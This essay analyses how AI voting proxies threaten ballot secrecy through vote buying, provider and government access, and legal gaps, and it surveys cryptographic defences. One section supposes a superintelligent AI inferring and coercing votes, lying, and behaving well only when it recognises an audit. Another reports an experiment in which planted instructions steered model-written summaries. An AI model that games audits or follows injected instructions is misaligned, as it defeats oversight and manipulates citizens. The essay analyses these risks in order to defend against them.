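Yet of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents, only 8 revised one, despite a weekly email that pointed each user to the action most likely to misrepresent them. Some of the other 83 may have checked and been satisfied. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, an article by the site's two builders, suggests that people don't bother to check when the outcome changes nothing. Binding votes would give them more reason to check, but also far more to check.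 The article warns that an agent whose user never comes back ends up reflecting the company that built the model.

Every agent in Habermolt can read all the opinions in a deliberation, because it needs them to look for common ground. Users can also connect agents that run elsewhere. This openness suits a debate, where people want others to hear them, but it would end ballot privacy in a vote. A voting proxy would have to be much more closed, so suppose only Sylvia can open hers.

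### What each kind of inspection proves

The memory file is the easiest thing for Sylvia to read. If it contains the sentence "Sylvia wants more visas for refugees", she will expect a yes on the visa bill. But the model still has to connect that sentence with the bill and weigh it against the rest of the file. Low and colleagues acknowledge that their users can read and edit the memory but can't trace how it shapes what the agent does later. The file is therefore only moderate evidence of a future vote, and weaker evidence of a past one, because she may have edited it since the vote. Anyone else who sees the file gets the same evidence she does.

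If a proxy's file contains only one instruction, to vote as a certain party recommends, almost anyone who reads it can work out how the proxy will vote. A vote buyer could ask the owner for such a file, or write it for her.

Sylvia can also rehearse the vote by giving her proxy the text of the visa bill and asking how it would vote. The real vote will match if the model, profile and text stay the same and the proxy's answers don't vary at random. A rehearsal can also convince a visitor, provided he knows that the program answering him is the one that will vote. But Sylvia may have told her proxy to answer yes in conversation and vote no, or she may be showing him a decoy whose ballots don't count. Rehearsing an old ballot shows how the proxy voted only if nothing has changed since.

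A log is the most direct evidence of a past vote, because it records what the proxy did. For future votes, it is only a track record. How much it convinces anyone else depends on whether Sylvia could have altered it. A suspicious buyer won't pay much for a text file she could have typed herself. He would probably accept a log that has the provider's digital signature or that he could match with an entry on the election's public list of encrypted ballots. Unfortunately, Sylvia would want those features too, because they stop the provider from hiding its mistakes from her.

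If her profile is a set of fine-tuned weights, running the model that uses them on ballots gives the same evidence as a rehearsal. But a copy of the weights also lets a buyer keep testing without her. He could try next month's bills, or several wordings of the same bill, and pay only those owners whose proxies would otherwise vote against him. He would still need to know that his copy matched the proxy that votes. He could check this with a fingerprint, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if any part of the file does. A careful provider might well give owners these fingerprints to help them detect tampering.

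### From a check to a receipt

Mainz and colleagues set vote buying aside because a voter can always depart from a forecast. Their reasoning depends on there being a human between the forecast and the ballot. With a proxy, the decision can be written as

*v* = *f*(*M*, *P*, *x*),

where *v* is the vote, *M* the model, *P* the profile and *x* the text of the question. Nobody can write down the corresponding function for a human voter such as Mary, but for a proxy *f* is a program. Anyone who has the model, the profile and the question can run it and obtain the vote that the proxy will cast.

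Suppose Sylvia has run the program on the visa bill, or read a signed log, and is satisfied that her proxy votes as she would. The same check would have convinced her employer if he had been sitting beside her. Because she can repeat it in front of him, the check is a receipt that she can sell or he can demand. A good password doesn't prevent this, because Sylvia can still let someone else into her proxy.

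Being able to prove a vote does not always lead to abuse. In Sweden, parties may hand out their own ballot papers outside polling stations, and voters may pick one in full view of others. Teorell, Ziblatt and Lehoucq (2016), in *An Introduction to Special Issue*, conclude that Swedes can therefore prove how they voted, although nobody there suspects the parties or the authorities of systematically violating secrecy. A receipt does harm only where somebody wants to see it, so it is less of a worry when a proxy votes on park benches than when it votes on how to direct a superintelligent AI.

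The argument also assumes that Sylvia can't fake the check. Designers of electronic voting systems have faced a simpler version of this problem. A voter who taps "no" on a screen wants to know that the machine hasn't encrypted a "yes". Finogina and Herranz's *Coercion-Resistant Cast-as-Intended Verifiability for Computationally Limited Voters* calls this kind of checking and coercion resistance "crucial but contradictory" properties. In the paper, the coercer sees everything the system publishes and afterwards demands everything the voter saw, so the voter must be able to fake her part of the record.

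They offer a design that lets her do so:

1. The voter chooses "no". The machine encrypts her choice and shows her a short code, which she memorises.
2. She presses a button, and a separate official device publishes a random number.
3. The machine uses the number to complete a mathematical proof, and publishes a list with a code beside every option.
4. She looks for the code beside "no". If it is the one she memorised, the machine encrypted "no".

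The check works because, before the random number appears, the machine can calculate the code only for the option it has really encrypted. Only the voter sees which code came first, and the published list doesn't show it. If a coercer wanted a yes, she can tell him that she memorised the code beside "yes", and he has no way to check.

So a check doesn't have to produce a receipt. But the design is hard to adapt to a proxy. It lets a voter confirm that the machine has kept to a choice she already knows, whereas the owner of a proxy wants to learn what the choice was, and often the reasons too. The design also requires that nobody watches the voter while she votes, and Finogina and Herranz say that meaningful coercion resistance would be impossible otherwise. Officials can guarantee her a few minutes alone in a booth every few years, but they can hardly guarantee her privacy every time she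 checks her proxy at home, where her husband may be in the room.

Faking may also become harder as technology improves. *Expanding the Toolbox* (Roenne, Finogina and Herranz, 2025) shows that newer cryptographic and hardware tools let voters prove how they voted and help coercers enforce their demands. Some of the attacks it describes succeed against systems that researchers had claimed, or even proved, to be receipt-free or coercion-resistant. The proofs relied on definitions that underestimated the tools available to voters and coercers, and the paper proposes new definitions. Similarly, even if a proxy's provider deliberately left its logs unsigned so that owners could forge them, a buyer might find another way to establish that a log was genuine.

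### Randomness, edits and overrides

A proxy might escape the argument if its decision were partly random. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness anyway, so suppose that Sylvia's proxy votes against its own conclusion with probability ε. Someone who inspects it then learns only the odds. If it concludes yes, it adds on average

(1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε

votes to the yes side's lead. At ε = 0.1 this is 0.8. A buyer who changes the conclusion from no to yes gets 80% of the effect he would get with a reliable proxy, and may pay less for it. But Sylvia's own influence has also fallen to 80%. Randomness makes her vote less valuable to a buyer only by making it less valuable to her.

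If the buyer can read the log, chance could still hide a few disobedient votes on the questions Sylvia cared about most. Even a proxy he fully controlled would vote against him about 20 times in 200. If she kept ten votes for herself, he would find about 28 votes against him, which is suspicious but might be bad luck. If she kept a hundred, he would find about a hundred, and she would have no excuse.

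Editing the file later looks more promising. Sylvia could show the buyer a memory file written to his instructions in the afternoon, take his money and change the file back in the evening. Habermolt's users could already do this. But the buyer can insist on seeing the log before he pays, or come back unannounced. A good record of edits would also help him. Low and colleagues want future memories to consist of separate items, so that users can trace which contributions each item shaped. The tracing that would help Sylvia find out why her proxy voted against the visas would also help a buyer find out that she had changed the file an hour after he left.

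A last-minute override protects Sylvia the most. If she can replace her proxy's vote just before the deadline, and no record remains that she could show to anyone, someone who reads her proxy can't be sure how she voted. She then has the same freedom that Mary had in the booth. Some electronic voting systems similarly let people replace a ballot they cast under pressure.

However, overriding a vote takes attention, and a lack of attention was supposed to be the reason people needed proxies. An owner who has sold 200 votes would have to reverse them one at a time, unless she edited the profile, which would leave a trace. Most likely she would reverse the few she felt strongly about and leave the rest as the buyer wanted. She would also want to know that the system had counted her override, which brings back the conflict that Finogina and Herranz describe. A coercer could also prevent any override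 by taking her phone until the deadline had passed.

### What a bought vote costs

A simple model gives an idea of how much a readable proxy might change the price of votes. Let *c* be what a seller loses, in money terms, by voting against her preference, *w* the payment, and *q* the chance that the buyer detects cheating, in which case he withholds the payment. A seller who complies gains *w* − *c*. One who votes her own way expects (1 − *q*)*w*. She complies if

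*w* − *c* ≥ (1 − *q*)*w*, or *q* · *w* ≥ *c*.

The buyer must therefore pay at least *c*/*q*. If checking a proxy costs him *m* and one check covers *N* votes, each vote costs him

*c*/*q* + *m*/*N*.

The figures below are illustrative and use *c* = $20 throughout.

| How the owner votes | *q* | *m* | *N* | Buyer's cost per vote |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| In a polling booth | 0.05 | $0 | 1 | $400 |
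| Through a readable proxy, checked for one vote | 1 | $50 | 1 | $70 |
| Through a readable proxy, checked for 200 votes | 1 | $50 | 200 | $20.25 |

The buyer saves money mostly because he can be certain how a proxy voted. In the booth, the seller has a 95% chance of keeping the money however she votes, so he has to offer twenty times what the vote is worth to her. With a proxy, he can pay her little more than the vote is worth to her, and the cost of the check is close to zero per vote when spread over many votes.

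Partial defences don't raise the price of a vote much. If edits and overrides reduced *q* from 1 to 0.5, a vote in the last row would still cost only $40.25. To bring the price back to $400, they would have to reduce *q* to about 0.05, which would make the proxy as hard to check as a vote cast in the booth.

A value of $20 may also be too high for most of a proxy's votes. If the proxy votes on thousands of questions that its owner has never thought about, she may feel that she loses ten cents or nothing by selling each vote. With *c* at $0.10 and a thousand votes per check, a buyer would pay 15 cents a vote, or $150 for all thousand.

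But these votes would be on a thousand different questions, and few buyers care about that many. Someone who wants to win one vote needs many owners, and would have to pay for a separate check on each owner's proxy. Prices would therefore be low only if the buyer had a broad agenda, as a party does, or if a broker checked each proxy once and sold its votes to different clients. Chilean landowners did something similar when they sold a party the votes of a whole estate.

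The same condition applies to threats, with the payment replaced by the harm *s* that the coercer can inflict. Suppose Sylvia's employer threatens to withhold a $200 bonus. If she votes in a booth, disobeying costs her an expected $10, less than the $20 she would lose by obeying, so she can ignore him. If he can read her proxy, disobeying costs her the full $200. If she obeys, the threat costs him only what he spends on checking the proxy.

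The model leaves out police, prosecutors and the cost of finding people willing to sell. It assumes that sellers trust the buyer to pay and that they weigh gains and losses coolly. It also assumes that one check covers 200 votes. That holds if the buyer reads a complete and genuine log after the votes, or if the owner can't change the profile after the buyer inspects it, but a glance at the memory file before the votes would not be enough.

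### How buyers monitor secret ballots

Candidates still pay for votes in many countries with secret ballots, and some have found ways to check how people voted. *The Puzzling Practice of Paying "Cash for Votes"* (Murugesan and Tyran, 2023) reviews the evidence. Parties in the Philippines have reportedly given voters carbon paper to copy their ballots or lent them phones to take photos. Rueda found more vote buying in Colombia where polling stations were smaller, probably because results from a small station reveal more about how each person voted.

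Other buyers pay for turnout or abstention, which they can check without seeing a ballot because anyone can watch who enters a polling station. They may pay supporters who would otherwise stay at home to vote, or pay opponents not to vote.

Much of this monitoring depends on people. Teorell and colleagues describe party brokers in Argentina who live in close-knit neighbourhoods and are skilled at working out how their neighbours voted. Argentine parties also print their own ballot papers, which voters can bring to the polling station. In a 2003 survey there, 37% of respondents said party workers could find out how a person had voted. A broker can watch only a limited number of neighbours, whereas software could read the logs of thousands of proxies in an afternoon.

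One historical finding appears to contradict the model. Britain's secret ballot of 1872 must have reduced *q*, so the payment needed to secure a vote should have risen. Yet Kam's study of 500 British elections, which Teorell and colleagues summarise, found that the price of bribes fell by half. But the price of a bribe differs from the cost of a changed vote. A candidate who can no longer check how people voted may refuse to pay *c*/*q* and instead hand out small sums, hoping some people keep their word. If he pays $10 a head and one recipient in forty changes her vote, each changed vote costs him $400.

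Kam also found that a larger share of campaign money went to food and drink and to getting likely supporters to the polls. This fits the model well, because candidates could still observe turnout after 1872.

Present-day payments are also far below $400. Murugesan and Tyran cite reports of $1 to $30 in the Philippines and $17 to $43 in India. Some sellers may have little preference between the candidates, which would make *c* small. Others apparently feel they owe something in return for a gift. In Paraguay, Finan and Schechter used an experimental game to measure how strongly villagers returned favours. A villager one standard deviation higher on this measure was 44% more likely to receive an offer for her vote, so the brokers evidently knew whom to approach. Voters may also take a cash gift as a sign that a candidate will look after people like them once in office, in which case the candidate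 doesn't need to check how they voted.

Whether the money changes results is less clear. Kramon's evidence from Kenya suggests that it does. Guardado and Wantchekon found small effects or none in Benin's 2011 presidential election, and only minor effects in survey data covering 17 elections in sub-Saharan Africa, although handouts were common. Some researchers attribute such results to voters taking the money and then voting as they please. If they are right, secrecy limits the damage even where it doesn't stop the payments, and voters with proxies others can read would lose that protection.

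A seller's decision depends on how likely she thinks the buyer is to discover her vote. Ascencio and Chang (2024), in *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?*, argue that an offer to buy a vote can itself make discovery seem more likely. They asked 1,043 Mexicans to imagine an election in which they supported one of the two leading candidates. Some read that a broker for the rival candidate had offered them goods, and others read that he had not. Of those with an offer, 34.0% thought it "not likely at all" that the broker could discover their vote, compared with 40.5% of the others. The share who thought it "very likely" was 16.3% with an offer and 11.8% without.

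The differences are modest, but Ascencio and Chang give a plausible reason for them. Voters don't know whether a candidate can monitor and punish them. If bribery is worthwhile only for candidates who can, a voter who is offered a bribe can infer that the candidate probably can. In a laboratory election that tested this idea, participants who received a bribe were more likely to doubt that their vote was secret and more likely to vote for the candidate who had paid them.

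A candidate who bluffs in this way about a polling station has to convince voters who have all seen the screen and the ballot box. The same bluff about a proxy might be easier to believe, because few owners would know where their proxy keeps its logs or who can open them. An owner might then be afraid to let her proxy vote as she wishes, even if nobody else can read it.

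## What providers, governments and the AI itself can read

A vote buyer needs Sylvia to open her proxy for him, but a provider that hosts the proxy on its own servers already has her profile, the model and the text of every bill, and can run them together whenever it likes. A government can read the same records if it runs the servers itself or can order the provider to hand them over.

### Knowing the result before the vote

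Suppose a single provider hosts the proxies of a million citizens. The evening before the vote on the visa bill, it runs them all on the bill's text. It then has the likely result and a list of how each citizen will vote.

Governments already commission polls before important votes, but a polling firm learns much less than the provider does. It asks perhaps a thousand people, some of whom refuse to answer or lie, and its margin of error on an evenly split question is about three percentage points. Respondents can also change their minds in the booth. The provider has an answer for every owner, and the proxy will cast it as her vote unless she steps in overnight.

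If the run predicts 499,000 votes for the bill and 501,000 against, the bill's supporters need 1,001 owners to change sides. No ordinary poll could detect so small a gap. The provider can find the most likely switchers by running each proxy on several paraphrases of the bill and picking out those whose answer depends on the wording. A provider that also ran a news feed could test dubious articles, like those that misled Sylvia's avatar, on a copy of each proxy and show the owner one that changed the copy's vote. Every ballot would still follow from the owner's real profile, so auditors checking for tampering would probably find nothing wrong.

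Choosing when to ask is even easier. Suppose support for a bill varies from week to week around 49%, with a standard deviation of one point. In any one week, it has about a 16% chance of being above 50%. If the weeks are independent, a government that can see the true figure has an 82% chance of finding at least one week with majority support in ten weeks. Real opinion changes more slowly, so the advantage would be smaller. Polls would provide hardly any of it, because the sampling error in a poll of a thousand people has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, which would hide most of the movement. The government could also test ten wordings of the question in an afternoon.

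The list of names also makes punishment possible. Unlike the guess about Mary, the provider's list changes when an owner changes her profile. If a government used the list to decide who got permits or public jobs, owners would have a strong reason to make their proxies vote the way the government wanted.

Hidalgo's open market of algorithms would limit the damage somewhat by dividing owners among several companies. But a provider with only 50,000 randomly chosen owners could predict the result to within about 0.4 points. Its forecast would be worse in practice because real customers are not a random sample, but it would still know how each customer was going to vote.

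No provider has been caught doing any of this, and none yet hosts proxies that vote in public elections. A commercial provider that did it would risk losing customers, but only if they could find out, and running a copy of a proxy leaves no trace on the owner's side.

### Gudiño-Rosero's warning

Gudiño-Rosero, who builds digital twins, warns at the end of his doctoral thesis that infrastructure built to represent citizens "could also be used to monitor, influence, or control them". He thinks the danger is greatest in democracies that are becoming more authoritarian.

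This is his judgement, which he did not test, but it is plausible. A new regime that seized last year's ballot boxes would learn little about anyone, because paper ballots carry no names. If it seized a provider's servers, it would have years of profiles that people had handed over under a government they trusted.

His experiments do provide some evidence about influence. He had language models write consensus statements from opinions given in a 2023 deliberation in the United Kingdom, and then planted a single manipulative instruction among the opinions. An instruction to support the proposal turned 79.2% of ambiguous statements and 58% of statements expressing disagreement into agreement. Models that write summaries may behave differently from proxies that vote. Still, the most balanced questions were the easiest to manipulate, and a provider would know which questions those were.

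Gudiño-Rosero suggests building twins of elected representatives if twins of citizens prove too hard to govern. He did this for Swiss lawmakers and had the agents of each party deliberate. Their joint statements covered a wider range of the party's views than its official communications did, mainly for parties of the left and centre. This approach avoids the secrecy problem because the twins are built from speeches and votes that are already public, but it would not give Sylvia the vote of her own that she wanted from a proxy.

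### Data protection and political opinions

European law treats political opinions as especially sensitive. In the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* prohibits organisations from processing data that reveals these opinions unless a listed exception applies.

Sylvia's emails about her health and her friends don't state her politics, but a provider would struggle to argue that most of her profile therefore falls outside the ban after the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022). The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but readers can deduce someone's sexual orientation from it. The Court held that publishing data that allows such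 deductions counts as processing sensitive data.

The Lithuanian court had also asked about political opinions, but the ruling mentions only sexual orientation. Political opinions look like the easier case, because Article 9 covers data "revealing" political opinions and data "concerning" sexual orientation. The Court accepted that "revealing" naturally includes indirect disclosure, but needed further argument to read "concerning" the same way. A proxy's profile is meant to let a model deduce political choices from it, so it would be odd if Article 9 did not apply.

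Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its data protection regulator, the ICO, tells political parties that they are processing sensitive data when they infer a sensitive fact about someone, no matter how confident they are in the inference. By that standard, the 92% guess about Mary would count as sensitive data.

However, the ban does not apply if the person has given explicit consent for specified purposes, as Sylvia presumably would when she signed up. Her provider could then lawfully hold everything it needed to predict her votes. If it used her profile to choose the date of a referendum, it would go beyond the purpose she had agreed to, but somebody would have to discover this before the law could be enforced.

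Article 9 also lets EU or national law stop people from lifting the ban by consenting. A legislature could use this to stop owners from letting providers read their votes, just as electoral authorities stop voters from waiving secrecy in the booth. A legislature could also widen access through another exception, which covers processing that a law permits for reasons of substantial public interest. Britain uses this exception to let registered parties process data on political opinions for their own activities, under narrow conditions, and a government that wanted the profiles would look for a similar route.

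The EU is revising these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission dropped a change to the treatment of sensitive data from its final proposal (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*). In October 2026 the member states agreed their negotiating position. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), this position would let companies process personal data without consent when developing or operating an AI system, provided they have a "legitimate interest". People would keep a right to object (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*).

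The word "operating" matters because a provider operates a proxy every time the proxy votes. But legitimate interest is a ground for processing personal data in general, and a provider would still have to satisfy Article 9. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states also want to allow sensitive data to be used in AI training, with safeguards. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow.

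### The voter's privilege in American courts

American evidence law protects the vote more directly. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 507 would have given everyone a privilege, or right to withhold evidence from a court, covering "the tenor of his vote" in a secret political election (Presnell on Privileges, *Don’t Want to Reveal Your Clinton or Trump Vote?*, 2016). Congress rejected all the proposed privileges and left federal courts to develop their own (Presnell on Privileges, *The Political-Vote Privilege*, 2014). Nicolas (2017), in *Electoral Evidence*, found that at least 41 states recognise the privilege and that none has explicitly rejected it.

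The privilege covers only testimony by the voter. Sylvia could refuse to tell a court how she voted, but the privilege would not stop the court from asking her provider. The rule against hearsay, which excludes many statements made outside court, would add only weak protection. Nicolas explains that courts may admit a person's statement of how she intends to vote as evidence of her state of mind. A memory file that contains "Sylvia wants more visas for refugees" looks much like such a statement. Casting a ballot is a legal act, not an assertion, so someone who watched a voter mark her ballot can testify about it. A court might admit a provider's log for the same reason.

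Courts sometimes have good reason to want evidence of how people voted. Washington State's 2004 election for governor ended with a margin of 129 votes, and there was evidence that nearly 1,400 people with felony convictions had voted unlawfully. Most states deny illegal voters the privilege of keeping their votes secret, but these voters may lie about how they voted, which Nicolas gives as one reason for courts to be cautious about such evidence. A proxy's signed log would remove that reason, so courts would be more tempted to ask for it.

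Votes can also matter in lawsuits that have nothing to do with elections. If an employee accuses her supervisor of discriminating against gay people, the supervisor's vote in a same-sex marriage referendum is more informative than a vote for governor. American voters now decide only a few such questions. A proxy that voted on thousands would create a detailed record relevant to almost any dispute.

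State rules leave further gaps. California's provision, as reproduced by Public.Law, denies the privilege to a voter who has "previously made an unprivileged disclosure" of her vote. An owner who tells her proxy how she would vote has arguably disclosed her choice to its provider too. The Idaho Supreme Court's *Rule 506. Political Vote* (2018) covers only a "political election conducted by secret ballot", and Hawaii's version, in Justia's *Rule 507 Political vote* (2023), covers only elections under a particular chapter of state law. A consultation on how a company should direct its AI might not qualify under either rule.

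The tribal code of the Bad River Band in Wisconsin has better wording. Its section *1.39.070 Ballot* lets a voter refuse to disclose her vote and also "prevent another person from disclosing" it, which could plausibly apply to a provider. Courts in some states, including Massachusetts and Kentucky, have refused to let voters waive the privilege. One concern is that people could bribe or intimidate a voter into waiving it, which is the old argument for compulsory secrecy.

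### Subpoenas for AI conversations

Much of a proxy's profile would come from conversations with a model, and American courts have begun to decide who can obtain those conversations. *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (from the law firm Loeb & Loeb, 2026) describes three cases, none involving voting.

In *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal defendant had used Anthropic's model Claude to prepare for talks with his lawyer. Judge Rakoff, of the federal court in Manhattan, ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the protection for lawyers' preparatory work covered the exchanges. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, so the law firm Loeb & Loeb seems to go too far in concluding that such chats can never be privileged.

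In the *New York Times* copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including chats that users had deleted. Those users were not parties to the case. So an owner who deletes an old opinion from her proxy can't be sure that the provider has deleted it too.

The third case most resembles the danger to voters. An undercover agent had learned that an unidentified suspect in a child abuse investigation used a chatbot to discuss certain topics. The Department of Homeland Security obtained a warrant ordering the AI company to search for matching prompts and identify their author. Few people would object to that use, but the same kind of search, applied to proxies, could be used to identify everyone whose profile opposed the visa bill.

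### Ballot, diary or business record

No court appears to have decided what a proxy's profile is, so the following classification is reasoning from the existing rules.

| Law | Likely treatment of the profile | Who could still read it |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection | Data revealing political opinions, whatever its form | A provider with the owner's explicit consent, or anyone a law authorises |
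| American voter's privilege | A statement of intention, not a ballot | A court that asks the provider instead of the owner |
| American rules on documents and logs | A business record on the provider's servers; something like a diary on the owner's device | Police or litigants with a warrant or subpoena |

American law does not protect diaries very well. The Fifth Amendment spares people from testifying against themselves, but Loeb & Loeb point out that it does not cover the contents of documents they created voluntarily. Investigators who want a diary usually have to go to its author, who then knows about the demand and can contest it, whereas a provider might hand over a business record without telling the user.

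Legislators could give the profile the strongest protection by declaring it part of the ballot. But providers could then host proxies only if they could run them without reading them, for example through encrypted execution.

### Running the proxy at home

Voters can also keep their data from a provider by not using one. Gudiño-Rosero argues that citizens should control the models, code and data behind their twins, and mentions Apertus and Mimir as projects that point in this direction. *Rewiring Democracy Series on The Renovator* (Schneier, 2026) describes Apertus as the Swiss public AI model.

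Public ownership does not guarantee privacy. If the Swiss state hosted everyone's proxies on its own computers, it would be both the provider and the government whose bills the proxies were voting on. A public model helps with secrecy when owners can download it and run it themselves. Experts can then inspect the model, while each profile stays on its owner's laptop or phone.

Owners would have to accept a smaller model, but they may lose less accuracy than one would expect. In the interview study by Park and colleagues, the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B did slightly better than Claude Opus 5.5. At four bits per weight, its weights take up 13.5 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold but most phones can't. The smaller version of Apertus, with 8 billion weights, would need about 4 gigabytes. Small models may be easier to mislead, however. In Gudiño-Rosero's experiment, Apertus 8B, like all the other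 models, was more vulnerable to planted instructions when opinions were balanced. Someone could hide such an instruction in the text of a bill.

Running a proxy on a home computer keeps its owner's views private only if the proxy's data stays there too. Loeb & Loeb note that even locally hosted models rely on outside services for search and other tasks, and that each request leaves a log. If Sylvia's proxy looks up arguments about refugees before it votes, the search company learns what it looked up. An automatic backup could copy her whole profile to a cloud provider, and whoever writes the proxy's updates could add code that sends the profile elsewhere.

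Keeping profiles on devices does limit the size of a leak. A thief who breaks into a central server may get a million profiles, while one who steals a phone gets only one, or possibly none if the phone is locked. Most phone thieves don't care about votes, but people who live with the owner may. A husband who knows the code to his wife's phone can open her proxy while she is asleep, and the GDPR is little help because it does not apply to purely personal or household activities. An owner in that position might be safer storing her profile with a company.

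### When the AI is the reader

The hardest reader to exclude would be a superintelligent AI that hosted the proxies, counted their votes or took its instructions from the result. None of the work on voting proxies or ballot secrecy discussed so far examines this case, so the following reasoning is unsourced.

An AI that hosts the proxies can read everything, just as a provider can. If it only counts the votes, officials could remove the names first. An AI that only takes instructions needs just the total, not individual votes, to know what people want. These restrictions might keep the ballots from the AI, but they would not stop it from learning how people had voted.

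An AI could work out how people voted from everything else it knew about them. A proxy would make this easier, because an AI that knew the proxy's model and the text of the question would have to guess only the owner's profile. If the AI could predict each vote on an evenly split question with 95% accuracy, then by the entropy formula used earlier for proxies, hiding the ballot would keep only 0.29 of the vote's one bit from it.

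Mary's landlord could not use a prediction to control her vote. A superintelligent AI might do better, because it could also predict how she would react to a threat. Suppose it judges correctly with probability *a* whether she obeyed, and inflicts a harm *s* whenever it concludes that she did not. She expects to lose *as* if she disobeys and (1 − *a*)*s* if she obeys. If obeying costs her *c*, the threat works when

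(2*a* − 1)*s* ≥ *c*.

At *a* = 0.5 the AI is only guessing, and the threat puts no pressure on her. At *a* = 0.75, a harm worth $200 puts $100 of pressure on her, enough to outweigh a preference worth $20. The factor 2*a* − 1 is also the gap |*p* − *q*| in Küsters and colleagues' definition of coercion resistance. A voting system could therefore hide every ballot perfectly and still fail to resist coercion by an AI that is good enough at judging people.

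If the AI can't be kept from knowing how people are likely to vote, secrecy from it would have to mean limits on how it uses that knowledge. Its operators could forbid it to store predictions about individual votes or to let them affect how it treats anyone. Similarly, employers can see that an applicant is a woman, but they may not reject her for it.

Landlords and employers can evade such rules by lying about their reasons, as Mainz and colleagues noted, and a superintelligent AI could presumably lie better. Auditors could look for discrimination by sending it pairs of requests from invented citizens who differed only in their politics, and comparing the answers. But it might recognise the test and behave well only while being tested. Citizens who wanted to vote for tighter limits on the AI would then have to trust it not to treat them worse for doing so.

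## Running and auditing a proxy without reading it

A rule against misusing a proxy's records protects the owner only if the provider obeys it. The owner would be safer if the provider could not read the records. On 21 February 2026, Vitalik Buterin proposed something close to this in a post on X about DAOs. These are online organisations whose members vote on decisions recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. A DAO faces thousands of decisions, and many members ignore them or hand their votes to someone with a larger stake.

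### Buterin's black box

Buterin wants each member to have a personal language model that infers votes from the member's writing, conversations and stated preferences. When it can't infer a vote, it explains the issue and asks the member. *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes two kinds of privacy in the plan, privacy of content, which keeps the data a model works on off the public ledger, and anonymity, which hides which member cast a vote.

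Buterin suggested a black box for decisions that depend on confidential information, such as a pay negotiation or an internal dispute. Each member's model would enter the box, read the confidential papers and send out only its judgement, so the member would never see the papers. The box is mainly meant to protect the organisation's secrets from its own members. But if only a judgement can leave the box, Sylvia's profile can also go in without her provider reading it. Her vote on the visa bill can show one way to build such a box from the tools Buterin names.

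### Committing to the profile

Before the authority announces the bill, Sylvia's phone computes a commitment to her profile. The commitment is a fingerprint of the file combined with a long random number, *r*, and takes a fraction of a second to compute for a text file. The authority publishes a list of every owner's commitment. Nobody can recover the file from its commitment, and the random number stops people from testing guesses, which would otherwise be easy for a profile that only told the proxy to follow a certain party. The provider can't secretly replace her profile with another, because nobody can find a second file that fits the same commitment. Sylvia has to trust her phone and the fingerprint function.

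A profile made of fine-tuned weights takes longer to commit to, because the commitment has to work with later proofs. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which develops proofs that a company trained a model as it claims, reports 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights. At that rate, 50 million personal weights would take about seven seconds. Proofs of training might eventually show Sylvia that her provider had tuned those weights only on her data.

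If Sylvia's entry on the list changed the night after a vote buyer's visit, he would know that she had edited her profile. To prevent this, every phone could publish a new commitment each day with a new random number, whether or not the profile had changed.

### Running the model unseen

Trusted hardware is an area of a processor that hides a computation from whoever operates the machine. It can also show which program it is running by signing the program's fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Sylvia's phone checks the signature, encrypts her profile so that only this chip can decrypt it, and sends it to the provider's data centre. The chip decrypts the profile, runs the model on the bill and outputs an encrypted ballot. The model runs at near its normal speed, so this is the most practical option for a large model today.

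Sylvia then has to trust the chip maker instead of the provider. She would be relying on the maker's keys and firmware, and on the chip not leaking information through side channels such as timing or power use (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such chips, often with physical access to the machine, which a provider has.

Multi-party computation spreads the trust over several companies instead. Suppose one digit of Sylvia's encoded profile is 7. Her phone splits it into two random-looking digits, 4 and 3, and sends one to each of two companies. Neither company learns anything from its own digit. To double the 7, each company doubles its digit, giving 8 and 6. These add up to 14, and the last digit, 4, is also the last digit of 7 × 2.

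If the shared model is public, the companies can multiply their shares by its weights in this way without communicating. But a language model also multiplies parts of the secret text together to compute which words bear on which others, which requires the companies to exchange messages at every layer. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) attributes much of the heavy overhead to this communication. Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a single computer calculate on data it can't decrypt, also adds heavy overhead. Sylvia might accept that overhead for one vote a year, but it would be hard to sustain for thousands. And if the two companies ever pooled their shares, they could reconstruct her profile without her knowing.

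### Proving the vote

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Sylvia's ballot would come with a proof that there is some profile *P* and some vote *v* such that

- a commitment to *P* is on the authority's list,
- *v* = *f*(*M*, *P*, *x*), where *M* is the public model and *x* the text of the bill, and
- the encrypted ballot contains *v*.

Anyone could use a proof to check that a proxy voted according to its owner's profile, without learning the profile, the vote or which commitment on the list is hers. Trusted hardware already attests to the computation, but someone who broke into the chip could read profiles and forge votes. Requiring a proof with every ballot would prevent him from making a proxy vote against its profile, though he could still read the profiles.

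Such proofs used to be impractically slow for language models. In 2025, *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) proved a run of GPT-2 in under 25 seconds, but GPT-2 is far too weak to act as a voting proxy. Proofs for much larger models became practical in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented another system and compared the two. For earlier systems, *DiFR* (2025) and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) report times on a model with 7 billion weights, and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured small models on an ordinary processor.

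| Figure from | Model | What the system proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---:|
| *DiFR* | LLaMA-2-7B | One token | 2,646 s |
| *Towards Verifiable AI* | Llama-2-7B | One full run | 388 s |
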